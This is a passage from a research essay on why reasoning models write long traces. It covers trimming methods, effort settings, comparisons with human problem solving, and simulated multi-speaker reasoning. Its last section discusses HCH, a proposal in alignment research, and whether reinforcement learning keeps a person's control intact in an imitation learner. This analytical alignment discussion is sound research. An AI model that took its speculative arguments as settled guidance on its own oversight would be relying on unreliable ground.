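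Wei and colleagues developed Dynamic Rollout Editing to cut the text that follows the answer. The method finds the first sentence in a trace after which a program can extract the correct result. Since that result may first appear in the middle of a calculation, the method looks from there on for a safe place to stop. It cuts the reasoning after that point, has the model write a new final reply, and keeps the edited version only if the reply is still correct. Training ranks edited answers above unedited correct ones, and both above wrong ones. The method also avoids penalising the reasoning that the edited and unedited versions share.

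*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* used a less direct method, ConfSFT, which trains a model to predict its own confidence instead of rewarding short answers. ConfSFT pauses a trace before a "Wait", makes the model give an answer, and calculates the model's confidence in that answer as Min and colleagues did. The model then learns to predict this value as a percentage. It trains on only 600 problems and is never asked to stop early. After training, it reasons through new problems as usual, without reporting its confidence.

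The table gives averages over five sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The two studies used different sets, so the accuracies are comparable only within each row.

| Method | Model | Tokens saved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Rollout Editing | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 27.9% | 71.8% | 72.3% |
| Dynamic Rollout Editing | Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
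| Dynamic Rollout Editing | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 24.7% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| ConfSFT | Nemotron-Nano-8B | 11.1% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| ConfSFT | Gemma-4-E2B | 10.3% | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| ConfSFT | Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| ConfSFT | gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 71.4% | 70.8% |

The largest model lost a point of accuracy with Dynamic Rollout Editing and 2.1 points with further training on ordinary GRPO. The loss may therefore come from the further training rather than from the shorter traces. Ordinary GRPO also slightly shortened the traces of all three models, so rewarding right answers doesn't always make traces longer, at least in models that have already learned to reason at length.

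A simple length penalty did worse, saving only 2–6% of tokens and lowering accuracy by 1.0–1.6 points. The penalty applies to the whole trace, including the part that leads to the answer. In an analysis of selected AIME problems, most of the tokens saved by Dynamic Rollout Editing came after the right answer had appeared. The method saved less on programming (8–17%) than on AIME (22–32%), perhaps because Wei and colleagues trained the models only on mathematics.

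These savings are well below the 41–52% of the trace that came after the answer when Min and colleagues measured other problems, so the edited models probably still write a good deal after they could have answered.

### Shorter traces with the same mix

L1, ThinkPrune and a method that trains models on their own concise solutions substantially changed the mix of episodes, but ConfSFT left it almost unchanged. ConfSFT may still have removed repeated checks, because ThinkARM labels much of a recalculation as implementing.

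It is less clear why learning to predict confidence makes a model write less. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* reports a control that shuffled the confidence values, so that each point in a trace was paired with a value from somewhere else. This eliminated the savings: Gemma's traces stayed the same length, and Nemotron's grew by 4%. Training the models to predict how far along they were in a trace, or whether their current answer was right, gave smaller or less consistent savings than training them to predict confidence.

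So the link between a point in the trace and the model's confidence there seems to matter. Before this training, Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95, although continuing from high-confidence points helped little on average. Its token probabilities contained the information, but the model didn't use it well to determine when to stop. Learning to predict the confidence may have made that information easier to use, though the experiment doesn't show how.

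Stopping a model from outside based on its confidence was much riskier. DEER, which does this, lowered Nemotron's accuracy on a set of programming problems from 44.2% to 17.4%. Accuracy was 45.1% with ConfSFT.

### When the model already has a method

Models use some of the text before the answer to find an approach. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested giving a model a suggested approach with the question. They had a model summarise earlier solutions as short notes on what to try and what to avoid. For each new problem, a search program added the most relevant note to the prompt.

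With notes from 93,000 other problems in the same collection, three reasoning models used 18.5% to 59.1% fewer tokens on 10,000 mathematics problems, and their accuracy changed by less than a point. Many of the notes probably fitted the test problems well because they came from the same collection. With notes from a different collection, token use on 120 contest problems ranged from 17.5% lower to 8.6% higher.

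Some of the saving may also come from the prompt, which told the models to keep their reasoning concise. On the programming tests, which had no such instruction, two models saved 10–16% and the third wrote slightly more. Still, the results suggest that a solver with a suitable method needs less search, just as de Groot's grandmasters needed to examine fewer bad lines to find a good move. A solver who doesn't know the method has to find it somehow, so the text spent looking for one is not an accident of training.

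Telling a model to be brief without giving it a method can make it less accurate. On problems where gpt-oss-120b normally wrote more than 10,000 tokens, two kinds of brevity prompt reduced its accuracy. With the notes, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 45% to about 80%. That gain may be inflated, because Zhao and colleagues selected these problems by the length of the model's original traces. If they also measured the original accuracy on those traces, the selection would favour attempts that had gone badly, and a second attempt would tend to do better even without help. The harm from the brevity prompts would then be more convincing, because accuracy fell when the selection alone should have raised it.

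### Paying for more effort

Many commercial models in 2026 let users choose how much the model reasons, with settings such as medium, high, xhigh and max. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares these settings using data from late May 2026. The token multiples in the table are approximate and are calculated from the paper's efficiency scores.

| Model | Change in setting | Test | Tokens multiplied by | Change in accuracy |
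|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High to xhigh | GPQA Diamond (science) | 1.7 | +0.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | High to xhigh | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard, many subjects) | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to xhigh | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to xhigh | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium to xhigh | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High to max | GPQA Diamond | 2.7 | −1.7 |
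| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High to max | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.6 | +2.4 |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two declines are a form of overthinking. The evidence is thin, because the 1.7-point decline on GPQA Diamond amounts to three or four of its 198 questions. The gain on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro are more credible, because those tests have 2,500 and 12,000 questions.

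Returns were much higher at lower effort levels. Wani and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the factor by which the number of tokens grew. On AIME, GPT-5.2 scored 8.0 on this measure going from a non-reasoning version to medium effort, but only 1.0 going from medium to xhigh. Across the models they compared, the return was highest on problems in which each step depends on the last, and lowest on tests of knowledge, where more thinking can't supply a missing fact.

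These comparisons are close to the token-limit experiment Wang proposed. At the highest settings, the models wrote far more for small gains, so most of the additional text made no difference to the result. But a higher setting can still be worthwhile when one more right answer is valuable.

### How much of the length is an accident

The best-supported estimate for the Qwen3 models is that about a quarter of the trace is unnecessary. Dynamic Rollout Editing removed 22–28% of their tokens with little change in accuracy, and PUMA saved a similar share by stopping models from outside. A better method might remove more, so a quarter is closer to a minimum than to the full amount. The estimate is also an average over tests made up largely of mathematics and science. The share could be much higher on a problem like the robe exercise and much lower on one the model can barely solve.

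Only part of this quarter was unintended. The division by length is the clearest case, since it seems to have entered some training code by oversight. Crediting the text after the answer is a side effect of judging each response as a whole. Not penalizing token use was a choice, and it lets a model learn from long searches that a penalty might have cut short. No study has trained one large model with and without each of these features, so we can't say how much each contributes.

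## A human strategy at greater length, or a different procedure?

People waste effort too, so a trace that is one-quarter unnecessary could come from either a human strategy carried out at greater length or a distinct machine strategy. Four things help to distinguish them: the operations a solver uses, how much control it has over them, how much effort each step takes, and where its behaviour came from.

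A solver is using a human strategy at greater length only if it uses human operations and controls them roughly as a person would. It can still qualify if each step takes it less effort than it takes most people, because a person with unlimited paper, time and patience would also find each step easy. The strategy's origin is only indirect evidence, since training can change a habit that a model picked up from people.

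### The case for a scaled human strategy

People also use all the operations that appear in a trace. De Groot's chess players restarted, Schoenfeld's students persisted with one approach, and Sudoku solvers list candidates. People rarely search as widely as a model, but most experiments give them only a few minutes and little reason to care about the result.

With more at stake, people can be very thorough. Johannes Kepler wrote that he had gone through one laborious calculation of the orbit of Mars at least 70 times. In the 1890s the American mathematician Charles Little spent six years listing 43 knots with ten crossings, and nobody noticed until the 1970s that he had included the same knot twice. Their working papers would probably look more like a model's trace than a three-minute attempt at the Game of 24 does.

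Models also tend to write more where people struggle. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. In "While the cook stirred the soup boiled over", the soup at first seems to be what the cook stirred. R1 wrote slightly longer traces for these sentences than for almost identical ones that don't mislead the reader. They also tested comparative illusions, which sound fine but make no sense, such as "More people have been to Paris than I have". R1 wrote over 1,000 tokens more for these than for ordinary comparisons.

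Some failures also look human. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 94,254 tokens on a problem it got wrong and 18,599 on another that it got right. Most of the additional text was continued calculation, with little extra checking or exploring, much like the work of Schoenfeld's students. When models were right, a larger share of the trace went to work other than direct calculation. For the model Kimi, the share was 80% when it was right and 41% when it was wrong, but for DeepSeek the difference was only 53% to 48%. Schoenfeld's mathematician also spent a larger share of the work on things other than direct calculation than his students did. The comparison is only suggestive, because it uses selected traces and the right and wrong answers can come from different problems.

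The origin of these habits is also consistent with a human strategy carried out at greater length. Base models write "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and a model can learn to backtrack from human text on the web. Reinforcement learning may simply have trained them to do this for longer.

### The case for a different procedure

Kepler's 70 rounds were successive approximations, and he used each result to adjust his next guess. R1 also went through the robe exercise several times, but it had nothing to adjust.

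*APR* (2026) suggests that many checks are like R1's. It used Gemini 3 Flash to find the sentence where each trace first stated an answer. The final answer was usually the same, even when the first was wrong, so the text in between seldom corrected a wrong answer. Min and colleagues saw many early answers change, but they forced the model to answer before it had stated an answer on its own.

*APR* also examined traces cut off by the token limit. In 23.2% of them, the correct answer had already appeared, and on average 60.9% of the trace was redundant. An exam candidate with the right result in their rough work would normally copy it into the answer box before time ran out. A model may have no information about how close its limit is, but it could have answered much earlier in these cases.

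Longer traces also contain proportionally more checking. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) turns each trace into a graph of claims and reports that the ratio of claims that check the solution to claims that support it rose with trace length, with a correlation of 0.53. A careful person with extra time would also spend much of it on checking, so this is only limited evidence for a machine strategy, and the kind of check matters more than the number.

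Models also persist on failing attempts, whereas people tend to spend longer on attempts that succeed. Wang finds the human pattern most clearly on difficult problems. On the hardest ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 38% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, compared with 14% on the easiest.

Finally, models don't get tired. Wang points out that a model and a person could predict the same improvement from another step but give it different weight. If training rewarded features of long answers for their own sake, the model would keep writing after the expected improvement had almost disappeared. R1 kept reasoning after it found the answer even on some of the ordinary sentences that Marjanović and colleagues used for comparison.

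### Copying out a trace by hand

R1's answers to the olympiad-level problems that Li and colleagues labelled averaged 9,250 tokens, or about 6,900 words. University students copying a passage by hand average about 23 words a minute. Someone who also has to think of the words might manage 20, and at that rate would need nearly six hours to write an answer of average length.

The table divides those hours according to Li and colleagues' labels. The last column is a guess at what a person would write down for the same work.

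| Episode | Writing time | What a person would probably write |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 minutes | Nothing, or a few underlined words |
| Analyse | 1 hour 47 minutes | A diagram and the main relationships |
| Plan | 20 minutes | A heading or an arrow |
| Implement | 2 hours 6 minutes | Each calculation once, with easy steps left out |
| Explore | 32 minutes | Rough notes, some crossed out |
| Verify | 35 minutes | A tick, or a short second calculation |
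| Monitor | 5 minutes | A question mark |
| Answer | 10 minutes | One line |

A person can check a calculation by rereading it, leaving only a tick on the page, whereas a model usually has to write the lines again. Much of the difference in length between human solutions and model traces could therefore come from what each has to write down.

Speech is a fairer comparison than handwriting, because the six hours reflect the slowness of handwriting more than the amount of reasoning. Newell and Simon's chess player spoke 115 words a minute, and at that rate someone could say all 6,900 words in an hour. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so an hour of thought about one is well within the human range.

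The part of the trace after the answer is more revealing. If R1 wrote as large a share of its trace after reaching the answer as the models Min and colleagues tested, someone copying the trace by hand would write for another two and a half to three hours after reaching the answer. Most people would stop long before then because their hand hurt. In one group of students, three quarters said they had paused to shake out their hands during exams of two to four hours.

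But a writer who never tired, had nothing else to do and would earn a large prize for the right answer might well use the whole six hours. After two checks by the same method, though, they would probably try something else, such as a smaller version of the problem or a different way of counting. They would also notice that they had written the same paragraph before. Some people do repeat themselves pointlessly, as when compulsive checkers return many times to a door they have locked. But they usually want to stop, and having more time doesn't make everyone behave this way.

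Such problems can also be solved with less than six hours of writing. *Learning to Reason* (2025) compared R1 with gpt-oss-120b on 242,000 mathematics problems that both had solved. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and those of gpt-oss about 3,500. At 20 words a minute, writing out an average response by hand would take almost ten hours for R1 and a little over two for gpt-oss. The shorter responses may rely on more unwritten computation per token, but they reached the same answers.

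A patient person would therefore be unlikely to write R1's text, though some stretches would be similar. They might produce as many words if we counted those they thought but didn't write. The differences would be greatest in the last few hours.

### Several speakers instead of one

A trace may seem strange as one person's notes because it is more like the transcript of a meeting. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models simulate a discussion among several perspectives. Meeting transcripts are also long and repetitive, and people in meetings raise objections that others have already answered.

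They collected traces from R1 and QwQ-32B, and answers from four ordinary models, on 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. On the same problems and controlling for length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's answers to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and the corresponding ordinary model were larger.

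Gemini also divided each trace among imagined speakers. When R1 reworded a sentence about hatred, Gemini found seven speakers, including one who suggested alternatives and another who objected when a suggestion changed the meaning. It found only one in V3's attempt.

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It attributed 82% of the text correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But the debates all had several speakers, so the test doesn't show what Gemini would do with one person arguing with themselves. The think-aloud transcripts from the Game of 24 would be a useful comparison, because each has a single speaker who may ask questions, object and change approach.

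R1 may also have picked up its conversational style from examples in its early training, so the comparison with V3 can't show that R1 developed this style because it was useful. Kim and colleagues' two interventions are better evidence.

In the first, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. They strengthened a feature that is active when someone expresses surprise with words like "Oh!" while a small model trained on R1's output solved 1,024 CountDown puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the traces became more conversational. Strengthening a random conversational feature also raised accuracy, by about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature.

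The model's traces also contained nearly six more checks on average, along with more backtracking. Solvers do better at CountDown when they keep testing combinations, so the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the "Oh!" that introduces them. Suppressing the feature made the traces less conversational but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. Accuracy should have fallen further if the model's usual performance depended heavily on the discussion.

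The second intervention trained Qwen-2.5-3B on CountDown with reinforcement learning. It rewarded only the answer and the format, yet questions and conflicts became more common as accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. At step 40 the model tried combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing "we" and remarks like "Again no luck", and Gemini identified two speakers. Reconciliations hardly increased, so the speakers competed more than they combined their ideas.

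Kim and colleagues then trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems before starting reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps. But the published sample monologue goes straight to the solution, whereas people in a dialogue can correct each other. The dialogues may therefore have taught correction, which Gandhi and colleagues had already found to help the same two models. Training on monologues with as many wrong turns as the dialogues would separate the effect of dialogue from that of correction. The experiments also used very small models and simple tasks (arithmetic puzzles and detecting false political headlines).

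Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The distinction may not be sharp in people either, since according to some theories, individual thought develops from conversation with others. If those theories are right, a trace that reads like a discussion could still follow a human strategy.

A real meeting is useful partly because its members know different things and make different mistakes, whereas all the speakers in a trace come from one network. Kim and colleagues measured how much the speakers differed in personality and apparent expertise, but not whether one speaker catches errors that another misses. In R1's solution to the round-table problem, the same disagreement between 240 and 720 came up repeatedly, and no speaker found its cause. People in a meeting can repeat themselves too, but usually someone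 eventually objects to the repetition.

### What the words can show

All of these arguments rely on text, which may not show the computation that produced the answer. Wang cites several papers that raise this problem, including one that urges researchers to stop treating the tokens before an answer as thoughts. On that view, writing "let me check" might help only by giving the network more time to compute, or it might do nothing.

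There is good evidence that a reasoning trace as a whole affects the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that smaller models trained on R1's output gave better answers when they reasoned first. The models drew on their earlier reasoning while writing an answer, and small changes to the network's internal values for that reasoning could reverse the result. These findings don't show that each sentence in the trace contributes what its words suggest.

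Evidence of waste has a similar limit. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* measures redundancy as the largest share of steps that can be cut from the end of a correct trace without changing the model's answer. A redundancy of 0.8 means that the first fifth of the trace is enough. The paper describes this as redundancy of information, not of computation. The answer no longer depends on the later steps, but the network may still be computing something while it writes them.

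The objection does not affect conclusions about when a model stops. Without knowing what happened inside the network, we can observe how long the model continued after it could have answered, and whether accuracy fell when researchers cut the trace short. We can also observe that failed attempts are longer than successful ones.

Conclusions about thoughts are much less secure. A repeated check doesn't prove that the model was in doubt, and a trace that never mentions colour doesn't prove that the network failed to represent it. People's notes and speech also leave things out, which makes comparisons with model traces more uncertain. The objection therefore weakens the evidence about operations much more than the evidence about control.

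### A verdict on the four points

The operations in traces favor the view that models use a human strategy at greater length, because people make the same moves. Researchers may have overstated the overlap by looking mainly for familiar and easily counted moves. Kargupta and colleagues examined 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 60% dealt with breaking a problem into parts, but only 16% with self-awareness and 8% with working backwards. In the small human comparison available, models also relied less on abstraction than people did. Both findings are reasons for caution, but neither shows models using an operation that people lack.

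The evidence on where models' backtracking and checking come from is mixed. Models probably learned how to do both from human text, but reinforcement learning determined how often they do them. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning included no demonstrations of how long a sensible person would keep working on a problem.

Each step takes a model far less effort than it takes a person, but that is consistent with the model using a human strategy at greater length. A person who could take each step with almost no effort would also search more widely and check more often. Low effort per step can explain why a solver would run 20 different checks, but not why it would choose the same check 20 times.

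The main evidence for a machine strategy is therefore in how models control their reasoning. They write more on problems that people find hard, so they share some of people's control. But they are worse than people at recognising when a line of reasoning has stopped producing anything new and when an answer needs no further work. This is not true of every reasoning model, as the much shorter responses of gpt-oss show. R1 and similar models probably use the same operations as people, but control them in a way that developed where extra tokens carried no penalty.

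### What an imitation learner would inherit

An imitation learner is a system trained to produce what a person would have produced. It could handle a task too large for one person, such as auditing a company's 50,000 invoices, either by working through the invoices with a very long scratchpad or by dividing them among many imitations of the same person.

Alignment researchers discuss an idealised version of the second approach called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from a machine that imitates how that person would answer if they also had the machine. Each imitated person can pass parts of a question to others, so nobody has to do more than a person can. For the invoices, one might plan the audit and pass each supplier's invoices to another, who passes each month's to a third.

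Proponents value HCH as a precise description of what someone would conclude with ideal time and help. Nobody has to define good judgement first, because every step is one the person would take. Proponents acknowledge that the result might still drift from the person's judgement, and that a more cautious person would make the system less capable.

Critics doubt that most work divides so neatly. Some does, as assembly lines show, and mathematics may too, but a single part that nobody can divide or finish alone blocks the whole task. Critics also expect that, among a huge number of helpers, a few will return wrong but convincing answers, and that these will spread furthest even if everybody means well.

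Defenders reply that much of the trouble in real organisations comes from conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. They add that a system with almost unlimited free labour could do a great deal of checking. Critics answer that even small teams with shared goals find coordination difficult.

R1's traces are relevant to the argument about free labour because a model that isn't penalised in training for using more tokens is in much the same position as someone with free labour. R1 did use tokens to check its work, but many of the checks repeated earlier ones and so could miss the same errors. Copies of one person would have a similar weakness because they share that person's blind spots. A thousand of them checking an invoice in the same way may be little better than one.

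R1's traces can't refute HCH, because R1 is not an imitation learner in the sense HCH requires. In HCH, a person would have taken each step, but no person had to approve the steps R1 learned through reinforcement learning. The argument that human steps preserve human judgement therefore doesn't cover R1, even where its sentences sound human. Developers who want to use that argument would have to show that later training left the person's control intact.

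Control matters because a system could judge each of the 50,000 invoices exactly as a careful auditor would and still miss the fraud if it never changed its plan. A real auditor who saw three odd payments to the same supplier would drop the original plan and look into that supplier.

Small departures from what the person would have done can also add up, as small gaps in a search do. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a departure and nothing corrects them, the system will match the person throughout about 95% of 50-step tasks but only about 5% of 3,000-step tasks. A system with good control would correct many of these departures.

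Pure imitation is also difficult for long tasks because, although finished solutions are plentiful, complete records of what someone thought during six hours on one problem are rare. The longest think-aloud sessions in de Groot's and Newell and Simon's work lasted about half an hour. An imitation learner would have to guess what the person does in the fifth hour, which might be to take a break or consult a colleague.

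Human judgement would be most useful on problems without a definite answer. Kargupta and colleagues found that models narrow to rigid strategies on such problems, although more varied reasoning works better. This weakens the case for trusting current reasoning models as extended versions of a careful person. Better evidence would come from recording people who work on large problems for several days, with enough paper and pay to make persistence worthwhile. Researchers could then pause the recordings at many points and test whether an imitation learner would change its plan, check something or stop where the person did.
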